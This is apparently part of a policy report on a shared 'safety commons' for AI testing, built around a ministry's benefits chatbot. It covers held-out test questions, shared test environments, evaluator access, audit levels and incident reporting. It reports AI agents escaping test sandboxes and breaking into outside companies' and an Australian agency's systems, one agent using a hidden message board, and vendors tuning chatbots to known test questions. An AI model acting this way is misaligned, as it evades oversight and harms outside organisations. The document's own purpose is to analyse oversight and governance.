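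The ministry has an advantage because its two hundred invented family situations are still unpublished. It could use a hundred to compare vendors and save the rest until just before it signs a contract. If the chosen chatbot gets 90% on the first hundred and 70% on the second, the drop is too large to be chance. Unless the second set was harder, the vendor has probably tuned its product to the questions it had seen.

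### What happens when everyone uses the same test environment

A test environment is a set of closed-off computers on which testers let an AI agent try things that would be harmful elsewhere. Building one is expensive, so a commons might share one among many users. Several accidents in 2026 showed that a single mistake in a shared environment can affect every user.

In May 2026, Google's Gemini entered the systems of three outside companies during a test of its cybersecurity abilities. Google confirmed this to reporters in September (Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*). Irregular, a security company with offices in Israel and the United States, ran the test. In August, Meta had confirmed to Fortune (2026) a similar incident with one of its models, also in a test by Irregular. Anthropic and OpenAI had reported similar incidents of their own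 a few days before Meta.

The cause was a set-up mistake that broke the test environment's isolation and gave the models internet access. Irregular described Meta's case as the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to The News. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) explains that the companies had deliberately turned off some of the models' safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities. Isolation was much more important with those safeguards off.

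The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor the companies whose systems its models had entered noticed the breaches for weeks, until Anthropic reviewed its records in late July. It found three cases in more than 141,000 test runs, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. OpenAI (2026) says that Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July and that Irregular told OpenAI two days later. The shared contractor that had spread the fault could therefore also pass on the warning quickly.

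The public found out much more slowly. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular informed all four developers in late July, but they disclosed the breaches separately, with Google last. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google thought its incidents did not warrant public disclosure because they had not harmed the hacked companies. This is a weak reason in a shared system, since other users need to know about a fault before it does harm.

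Sharing an environment makes accidents rarer but larger. Suppose any one environment has a 5% chance of a serious fault in a year. If four developers each use their own, the chance that at least one has a fault is about 19%, but the chance that all four do is less than one in 100,000. If they share one, the chance of any fault falls to 5%, but that fault affects all four. The average number of affected developers is the same either way, so whether sharing is better depends on how bad it is when a fault affects all four at once.

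Separate environments have accidents too. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity test on its own systems, and agents took unauthorised actions outside the test. OpenAI reports that the test started on 25 July and that the institute noticed unusual activity on 28 July and contained the problem within about an hour. The institute paused its most dangerous cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that the institute could resume most of its testing after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs the tests. Irregular had also stopped its affected tests after the July discovery. If every government relied on one environment, a pause like these would leave all of them unable to run such tests for weeks.

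A commons should share the design of a test environment rather than put everyone on the same machines. Each user could then run a separate copy, although mistakes in the design can still appear in every copy. Someone other than the designer should check each copy before the first dangerous test. Lessons from accidents are easier to share than machines, and some of this sharing is happening. Irregular is writing a paper on safe testing practices, OpenAI planned to bring institutes, evaluators and other companies together to improve them, and the Australian government has published *Securing AI testing environments*.

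The column in SC Media argues that customers should be able to find out, months later, whether a fault affected their own tests. To make that possible, the commons would have to keep a dated record of which version of the environment each user ran and how it was set up. It would also need a rule that anyone who finds a fault must tell every other user within a few days, even if nobody has been harmed.

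The ministry's chatbot only answers questions, but the next version might file claims for parents. A careless test could then change a real family's payments. Staff should test that version with invented families on a separate copy of the benefits system. Before they start, a second person should confirm that the copy can't reach the real system.

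## Do shared tests matter without access to models and a duty to act on results?

A careful test of the benefits chatbot doesn't help parents if the vendor won't let the social affairs ministry run it, or if the minister signs the contract whatever the score. A shared tool makes a service safer only if a suitable test exists, someone has permission to run it on the model the service uses, the people in charge believe the result, and somebody responds by rejecting the product, repairing it or changing a rule.

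The chances of these four things multiply. As an invented example, suppose a suitable test exists in 90% of cases, testers get access in 50% of those, officials believe the result in 80% of those, and someone acts on it in 50% of those. All four then happen in only 18% of cases. A better catalogue that provided a suitable test in every case would raise the total to only 20%, while a rule that raised the chance of action to 90% would bring it to 32%. But in a language with hardly any tests, a suitable one might exist in only 20% of cases, which would make the total 4%, and new test questions could quadruple it. A commons therefore helps most where tests are missing, and least where vendors or officials are the obstacle.

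A commons can also help a little with the other three links. It can write standard contract terms for access, although only those who control a model can grant that access. It can make results easier to believe by publishing its methods. OpenAI argues that the most useful evaluation reports specify what claim the test was designed to support, and a commons could include a field for that claim on a standard form. It can also suggest pass marks, but it has no authority to make buyers or developers follow them.

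### What each level of access can show

| Access | Question it can help to answer | What testers could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Public interface** | How does the product answer users today? | Changes the vendor makes next week |
| **Versions without safeguards** | What could the model do if its safeguards failed? | Riskier models that the company uses only internally |
| **Internal records** | Did the company run the tests it claims, and follow its own release rules? | Records that the company left out |
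| **Staff** | Do people follow the written rules in practice? | Things that staff are afraid to say |
| **Weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior)** | Does the model hide abilities, or behave better when it recognises a test? | Deliberate deception by the company |

The ministry can learn most of what it needs from the public interface if it tests the version that parents will use. The score can still go out of date quickly, because a vendor can change the chatbot's instructions, filters or source documents while keeping the same model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this "configuration drift" in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

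Deeper levels of access matter more for the most advanced models. Until recently, outside testers often got only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, partly because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally. Its example is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo Research does this kind of testing, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument about timing is hard to dispute.

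Access is much less of a problem with open models, whose weights anyone can download. The national institutes used only open models in their first two joint exercises. If a vendor builds its chatbot on an open model, the ministry could hire an engineer to test that model without asking anybody, but it would still need the vendor's permission to test the finished chatbot.

### How testers get access now

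Testers mostly get deep access through agreements that companies are free to refuse. In 2024 OpenAI promised the American AI safety institute early access to its next major model, as The Decoder reported. Such agreements can work. According to Brundage and colleagues, pre-release testing by the British and American institutes has found safety problems that developers then fixed.

Private evaluators have had some access too. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. Outside reviews sometimes change what a company publishes. After reviewing part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version, though revising a report is a weaker response than delaying a release.

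In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI went further and pledged to host *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, says that a METR team had started. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

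Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. Those in the lowest of its three tiers, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Anthropic also chose Accenture, a consulting company with which it already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. It also reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter against embedding firms that do other significant business with the company they assess.

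OpenAI's version is more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' controls. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI chooses which employees the team may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names.

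Transluce's embedded assessment pilot with OpenAI runs for six weeks, starting in early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides on each request for more access and may ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. However, Transluce may report which requests OpenAI refused, and it will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It takes no payment from OpenAI. It will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Shared standards like this are a good example of what a commons can contribute without any power over companies, because they make it easier to see which evaluators were free to investigate properly.

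Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman pledged on 12 September. Transluce's own description supports this argument. The arrangements also depend on staff feeling free to talk. In October OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC story.

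Independent researchers who have no agreement with a company mostly have to use its public interface, and the company may close their accounts if their tests look like misuse. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed a *safe harbour* to protect them. Companies would promise not to sue people who tested models in good faith and reported flaws responsibly, or suspend their accounts. Outside bodies could help decide who qualified.

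The proposal hasn't become a general rule. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still listed targeted safe harbours among the measures policymakers and developers needed to introduce, limited to auditors who follow established good practice. Some companies offer narrower help, such as Anthropic's public form for reporting security flaws. The form helps researchers who have already found a problem, but it doesn't necessarily protect them while they look for one. A commons could keep a list of researchers who had agreed to common rules, to help companies tell them from attackers.

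### The companies' promises in New Delhi

At the summit that recognised the Trusted AI Commons, companies made two promises. TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and four Indian developers among the signatories of the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments.

The companies' first promise is to publish anonymised, aggregated information on how people use their systems (Fortune, 2026). IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* explains that this information is meant to inform policy on jobs, skills and productivity. The ministry might learn from it how many people ask chatbots about benefits, but not how many get a wrong answer.

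The second promise, to strengthen evaluations across languages and local contexts, is closer to what the ministry needs. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) describes it as clear but nonbinding, and as the first of its kind. But companies can still choose their own tools and methods, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*. A company could therefore keep its promise by running a private test in Hindi, without using anything from the Trusted AI Commons.

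None of these accounts mentions a duty to let outsiders test a model, or to fix or withhold one that performs badly. Still, if the ministry's vendor builds on a signatory's model, the ministry can use the second promise to request the signatory's results in the ministry's two languages, and even an evasive answer would be informative.

### Which rules create demand for a test?

The European Union has the strongest powers over general-purpose models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on providers of these models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, require a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to test them with standardised, up-to-date protocols and tools. This creates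 demand for shared tests, although the Act doesn't name one. Koivula and Tlaie note that the Act's code of practice also sets out when providers need independent assessments.

Companies have responded by writing down how they work. OpenAI designed its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European rules, and it covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These rules may therefore increase demand for tests of extreme risks but do little for tests that check for wrong answers about child benefit.

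Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. A legal duty to undergo an audit gives auditors work, and they will want methods they can defend in public. But the law won't help a commons if each auditor uses its own private test. California's auditor registry has a similar problem, since it would help buyers find an auditor but wouldn't settle which test the auditor should run.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Anthropic describes the accord's auditing clause as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, and mentions no particular test. The accord had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when announcing its embedded assessors seven weeks later, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But "auditor or evaluator" can cover very different kinds of work. For example, Goodfire, one of the four firms, will mainly report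 to OpenAI's own researchers.

### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check whole companies rather than single models. A public product that behaves safely is little evidence that the company is safe if it uses a riskier version internally or protects its model weights less well than its website. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much readers can conclude from an audit.

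| Level | Typical access | Rough cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | A few weeks or months with one system, plus limited internal information | $300,000–600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| **AAL-2** | Several months, with internal documents, samples of logs and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Undisclosed systems and sophisticated fraud |
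| **AAL-3** | Several years, with full access to models and records | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| **AAL-4** | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of cheating |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI, and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered the top two levels not yet feasible, and they call their cost estimates highly uncertain. Transluce's pilot at OpenAI is about as long as an AAL-1 audit but includes some of the documents expected at AAL-2. Even METR's access at Anthropic falls short of AAL-3, because auditors at that level could examine anything.

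Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would get more work if companies adopted its proposal. But the levels also make it harder for an auditor to oversell a quick check. "Independently tested" could mean that an auditor spent three weeks using a public interface or three years inside the company, and a reader can't judge the claim without knowing which.

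The proposal covers companies that build advanced models, so it would leave out a small vendor that only builds a chatbot on top of one. Brundage and colleagues say such products need their own checks, suited to where people use them. A commons could clearly help here. The ministry couldn't pay for even the cheapest audit, which would cost about as much as maintaining Inspect Evals for a year at its 2025 funding level.

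### Can demand exist without a law?

One view is that a commons without legal force has no practical effect, because companies choose their evaluators, set the terms and can end the arrangement. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in decisions. Voluntary testing can also put careful companies at a disadvantage, since they pay for it and their rivals don't.

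The opposing view is that buyers, insurers and public comparison can create demand for testing on their own. Koivula and Tlaie point to Germany, where a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865. More than twenty entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. That association grew into the TÜV system of safety inspection. In AI, an insurer could similarly offer lower premiums to companies that pass an outside test.

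However, a boiler's owner loses the boiler when it explodes, while the parent bears the loss when a chatbot gives a wrong answer about child benefit. An insurer has no reason to care about the chatbot's accuracy unless the vendor has to pay for such mistakes. Koivula and Tlaie themselves conclude that insurance needs strong liability laws to work. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers exclude harm from AI altogether, and they want governments to require explicit cover when buying from leading AI companies.

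Public comparison is easier to start. In a survey of AI companies, Future of Life Institute (2025) asked how long they had let outsiders test a model before release, and on what terms the testers could publish. One company said more than three weeks, and another said more than two. Publishing the answers side by side can embarrass the company that offers the least, but it can also mislead readers, because four weeks of shallow access may be worth less than one week of deep access. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

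A commons can be useful without legal force, since developers fixed problems that the British and American institutes found under voluntary agreements. But voluntary agreements only work on companies that are willing to take part, and those may be the ones that need checking least. Buyers can also require tests because vendors want their business, and a contract makes the vendor's promise enforceable even if no AI law requires a test. For the most advanced models, though, no single customer matters much to the developer, so a law is probably necessary.

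### A ministry makes the test a condition of purchase

Brundage and colleagues recommend putting audit requirements into public purchasing. The ministry can do something simpler with a shared test. Its call for bids could set these conditions:

1. Each vendor gives the ministry's testers an account on the exact version it wants to sell.
2. The ministry publishes the method and some practice questions, and keeps its 200 real questions private.
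3. Caseworkers mark the replies without knowing which vendor's chatbot wrote them.
4. A chatbot that gets fewer than 180 answers right is out of the competition.
5. If the vendor later changes the model, its instructions or its sources, the chatbot has to pass again on new questions before parents use it.

The number of questions matters as much as the pass mark. A chatbot that is truly right 85% of the time, which the ministry considers too low, has about a 2.5% chance of reaching the 90% pass mark by luck with 200 questions, but about a 22% chance with 50. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time would still fail nearly half its tests, so a vendor needs a more accurate one to be confident of passing. Unlimited retries would weaken the test. With five attempts on fresh sets of 200 questions, the 85% chatbot would have about a 12% chance of passing at least once.

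The commons would supply the software, the marking guidance and the wording of these conditions, which the ministry's lawyers could adapt. It could also make vendors more willing to bid. For example, a vendor won't bid for a contract that would earn it $15,000 if setting up access and preparing for the test costs $20,000. If five ministries accept the same set-up, that cost falls to $4,000 per contract, and the vendor has a reason to bid for all five. The test questions can still differ to reflect each country's benefit rules.

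The fifth condition is the hardest to enforce. The company behind the underlying model may replace it without asking the vendor or the ministry. A vendor could promise to use a fixed version, or an open model that it runs itself, but old versions eventually stop getting security updates. The contract should therefore require notice of any change and let the ministry stop payment if the vendor conceals one. The ministry can rerun a few private questions every month to look for unannounced changes.

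If every vendor refuses all these terms, the ministry has to choose between an untested chatbot and no chatbot, and a minister who has already announced the service will be tempted to waive the test. The rules could allow a waiver only if the minister signs it, gives reasons and publishes it before the contract starts. Parents would then at least know that the chatbot had not passed the test, and staff could keep the telephone line open for anyone who wanted to check an answer.

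## Can monitoring and incident reports be pooled across countries?

A test finds only the faults that its questions cover. Suppose the benefits chatbot gives wrong answers to widowed parents with a foreign pension, who account for one conversation in 5,000. Even if the social affairs ministry's 200 test questions resemble real conversations, there is only about a 4% chance that one of them covers this case. Once the service handles 40,000 conversations a month, about eight of these parents will get a wrong answer each month. Monitoring could reveal the fault, but only if somebody notices and reports it, and a parent who believes the chatbot has no reason to complain.

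Testers choose what to look at and when to stop, but monitoring continues for as long as people use the system, and it depends on many reporters who each see a small part of what happens. The company that keeps the logs sees the most, but it also has the most to lose by reporting what it sees. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which he called "only one of 80 known incidents" (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The lawsuit is about weak safeguards, not the disclosure, and OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem. Still, OpenAI had published a detailed account of the attack before the state sued it, which may make lawyers at other companies wary of disclosing incidents.

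### What countries pool now

Most of the public record of AI incidents comes from journalists. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to scan news articles, find those that seem to describe harm or danger from AI, and group the ones about the same event. Nobody has to file a report, so the monitor covers many countries with little effort, but the software can't verify whether an article is accurate.

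Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, which is run by a non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative. Reports are usually links to articles, and editors decide whether each one describes an incident and whether they already have it. The database passed 1,000 incidents in 2025. Its editors can reject rumours, but they rarely have access to a company's records.

Agarwal and Nene (2026), in *A Federated Architecture for Sector-Led AI Governance*, argue that self-driving cars and social media dominate general databases like these, while incidents in telecoms and energy are severely under-reported. A low count could also mean that AI has failed less often in those industries, and press coverage can't show which explanation is right. But the bias they describe is plausible, because journalists write about failures that are visible and surprising. If a chatbot caused eight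 families a month to lose their child benefit, in a language few foreign reporters read, the failure would probably never appear in either collection.

In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework, essentially a shared form. It has 29 items, seven of which are mandatory for a complete report. Countries that use it can compare their reports, but the framework doesn't require anyone to fill in the form.

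The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning of it. The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets public benefits, will normally allow 15 days once they apply.

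| Source | Who reports | Who checks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OECD monitor** | Journalists, indirectly | Mostly software | Whatever the press doesn't cover |
| **AI Incident Database** | Anyone, mostly using press reports | Editors | Much the same, plus cases nobody submits |
| **EU duty** | Providers of the most capable models | The AI Office, which can demand documents | Incidents that companies overlook or don't consider serious |

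The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents is unclear about what counts as serious. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. A dispute has already arisen over a later incident known as "RubyGems". OpenAI filed no formal report on it, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). Even when a company does report an incident, the report goes to a European regulator, so a ministry in Nairobi or Dhaka doesn't see it.

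### Two delays in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face and a break-in at an Australian government website show where the time goes. The table uses local dates.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents break in** | 11 July | 19 June (18 June in the United States) |
| **OpenAI identifies its own agents** | 20 July | By 12 August |
| **OpenAI tells the victim** | By 21 July | 10 September |
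| **The public learns of the break-in** | 16 July | 24 September |

In the first case, the earliest warning came in late May, when a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't know the message board existed. Staff repaired the damaged system, and the tests resumed. Agents then broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July by OpenAI's timeline, although Fortune (2026), using dates from Hugging Face, puts the start of the attack at 9 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents on 20 July, after an alert on its internal systems, and said so publicly the next day.

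A duty to report within five days of discovery would have changed almost nothing here, because OpenAI went public within about a day. The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that the European Commission also heard before the public did. A duty to report near misses might have done more. If OpenAI had been obliged to report the forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the attack, somebody would have had to work out what it meant.

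Requiring companies to check their own records whenever another company discloses an attack could also have helped a little. OpenAI's agents kept breaking into the company's own networks until 19 July, so a check on 17 July might have stopped them two days earlier.

Outsiders can't fully judge what went wrong before July. Fortune reported that OpenAI asked the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July. The late-May warning fell outside that period. For a reporting system to help people learn from accidents, its investigators need to be able to choose which dates they examine.

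The Medicare case was much slower. An OpenAI agent, asked by the company to research medical spending, got into a statistics portal for Australia's public health insurance system and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI discovered this only when it reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from emails tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public, where staff found the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident on 19 September.

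83 days passed between the break-in and the email. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover what its agent had done, and then at least 29 to tell anyone in Australia. A five-day reporting limit would have brought the email forward to 17 August at the latest. If the agency had then reacted as quickly as it did, it would have closed the portal on 22 August instead of 15 September, giving anyone else who found the flaw 24 fewer days to use it.

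But no reporting deadline would have shortened the first 54 days, since a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. Catching the incident sooner would have taken a duty to look for it. OpenAI now wants California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The proposal covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise that organisation's confidential information. Defining incidents by what the model did is sensible, because a duty that applied only to serious harm might well have excluded the Medicare breach, which Australian officials rated as low impact.

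The first report may also be wrong. OpenAI said in an email on 10 September that its review had found no evidence of access to credentials (passwords and similar keys). Its public statement at the end of the month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, as quoted in The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*. The risk of error doesn't justify waiting to report. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian inquiry in October that it is "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Everyone who received the first version needs to get the correction.

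Governments also have reasons to keep incidents quiet. On 18 September a senior official at the Australian agency wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without mutual agreement. He may have wanted time to finish the repairs, which would justify a delay of a few days. But without a deadline for publication, a company and an embarrassed agency could easily agree never to disclose a breach.

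A commons could fix some of this without legal power. A list of security contacts who answer at any hour would have saved most of the 36 hours, and automatic copies to national AI institutes would have saved most of the nine days before Australia's institute heard. Only a law, or a strong promise, could have dealt with the 29 days. Australia is reviewing whether to require notification, and Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting.

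### How American aviation got pilots to report mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood an ambiguous clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake near the same place and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning on to pilots at TWA.

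The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, the space agency, to run it instead. NASA knew aviation well and had no power to punish anyone. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976, with the FAA still paying for most of it. It works like this:

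1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin attendant describes what happened and gives a name and contact details on a separate strip.
2. Analysts read the report, and may phone the reporter if something is unclear.
3. They send the strip back as proof of the report and remove details that could identify the reporter.
4. If the danger is urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever can fix it.
5. The anonymous report can then go into a public database.

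Filing a report can spare someone who has broken a rule a fine or suspension. The FAA may still record a violation, but it waives the penalty if the mistake was accidental, the person has had no violation in the past five years, and they filed the report within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

The system started with about 400 reports a month and now gets roughly 100,000 a year, with more than two million received in all. These counts don't measure how safe flying is, because they also depend on how often crews report. Suppose 200 planes a year stray onto the wrong runway, and the share of crews who report it rises from 10% to 20%. Reports double from 20 to 40, although flying is no more dangerous. Analysts also can't verify most of the accounts, and once they have removed the names, nobody can ask the crews follow-up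 questions.

The EU's nearest equivalent copies only part of this. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a secure inbox through which employees and contractors of AI companies can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions. But the AI Office both runs the inbox and enforces the law, an arrangement American pilots distrusted in 1975. Anonymity reduces this problem for an engineer who wants to expose an employer, but it does little for a company that might admit a near miss in exchange for leniency.

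Some of aviation's advantages won't transfer to AI. A pilot knows at once when two planes come too close, while OpenAI had to search billions of runs to find the Medicare breach. The FAA can waive the suspension of a pilot's licence, but most AI developers don't need a licence. Reports are also harder to keep anonymous when only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, since a few technical details may identify the company. The aviation model fits the ministry better than the laboratories. Thousands of caseworkers around the world see chatbots give wrong answers, and they would be more likely to report them if the reports didn't go to their own minister.

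### How rivals share data on nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and still isn't in force. It must be ratified by 44 named countries, and it lacks nine of those ratifications, including those of the United States, China, India and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Yet the network for monitoring the ban has operated for more than two decades. A preparatory commission in Vienna has built about 300 of the 337 planned stations and laboratories, with roughly $130 million a year in funding from the signatories. The United States, China and Russia host some of them.

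The stations detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-pitched sound in the air, and they sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Data from several stations can be combined to locate an explosion. If the vibrations travel at 10 kilometres a second and reach one station 100 seconds before another, the source is about 1,000 kilometres nearer to the first. Data from more stations narrow down the position. The pattern of the waves helps distinguish an explosion from an earthquake, and traces of radioactive xenon can confirm that the explosion was nuclear.

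A data centre in Vienna analyses the signals and gives signatories both the raw data and its own results. Each government decides for itself what happened, so the centre doesn't accuse anyone. Rivals can therefore use the same data without accepting each other's conclusions, or even the centre's. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. Its data also help to warn of tsunamis, which gives governments a reason to fund it in years without a test.

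Until the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is in force, inspectors can't visit a suspicious site, and a host country can stop sending data. After a deadly explosion at a Russian naval test site in August 2019, several Russian radiation stations stopped sending data for days, though stations elsewhere had already detected the blast.

AI has hardly anything like those other stations. No government can keep the seismic waves from an explosion inside its borders. But when a model deceives its testers or gives a parent the wrong answer, often the only trace is in a private log, which its owner can withhold without anyone abroad noticing. Attacks on outsiders are a partial exception, because the victim has logs too. Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. The Australian agency also had logs, but it learned of its intruder from OpenAI's email.

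An AI network could still copy the practice of sharing data while leaving each country to reach its own verdict. Governments could exchange technical descriptions of attacks without having to agree on who was at fault, and possible victims could use those descriptions to search their own logs.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are planning a much narrower exchange. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, but neither quoted passage defines an incident. The two are nearly identical, except that the US version uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, instead of "AI".

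On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was still describing the US-China AI incident channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Two days later EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the two governments were developing it and also planned to exchange good practice in testing advanced models. That exchange is closer to what a safety commons does, though it would involve only two countries.

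Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to tell each other, and they would probably also need technical staff for the job. He thinks an agent that breaks into websites in the other country is a likely trigger.

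If OpenAI's agent had entered a Chinese portal in June instead of an Australian one, Washington could have warned Beijing only after OpenAI had noticed and told Washington. A hotline can save hours once officials know about an incident, but OpenAI's part alone took weeks. A hotline may be most useful for preventing misunderstandings. Chinese officials who found an American company's agent in a hospital network would want to know quickly whether it was an accident or an attack.

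### India's plan for linked databases

Agarwal and Nene propose a design that could include many more countries. Each industry in India would have its own incident database, run by a body that already knows the industry, such as the central bank for finance or a telecoms agency for telephone networks. Regulators would use existing laws to make companies report high-risk incidents, while reporting minor ones would be voluntary. Every database would use the same format, so India's AI Safety Institute could combine the anonymised records and look for patterns across industries.

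Countries could then link their databases in the same way. For instance, they could send national telecoms records to the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, while keeping control of the original files. The shared format is the part of the plan that is furthest along, since an Indian standards body was already finalising it when the paper appeared in March 2026.

Agarwal works for India's telecoms department, which would gain a role under this plan. The paper's case study describes how the system would be organised but doesn't show how well it performed. The design has an advantage over collections of press articles because regulators can compel reports. But Agarwal and Nene acknowledge that it needs mature regulators and standards bodies, and that it could make coordination worse in countries without them. Monitoring also tends to be weakest in those countries,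 and some would need a regional body to keep their records.

An industry database would suit the social affairs ministry fairly well, because benefit systems have more in common with each other than with banks or power stations. One complaint a year about widowed parents with foreign pensions looks like a caseworker's mistake. But if twelve ministries that use the same vendor each file one, someone reading the reports together would suspect the chatbot and could ask every ministry to try the same question the same day.
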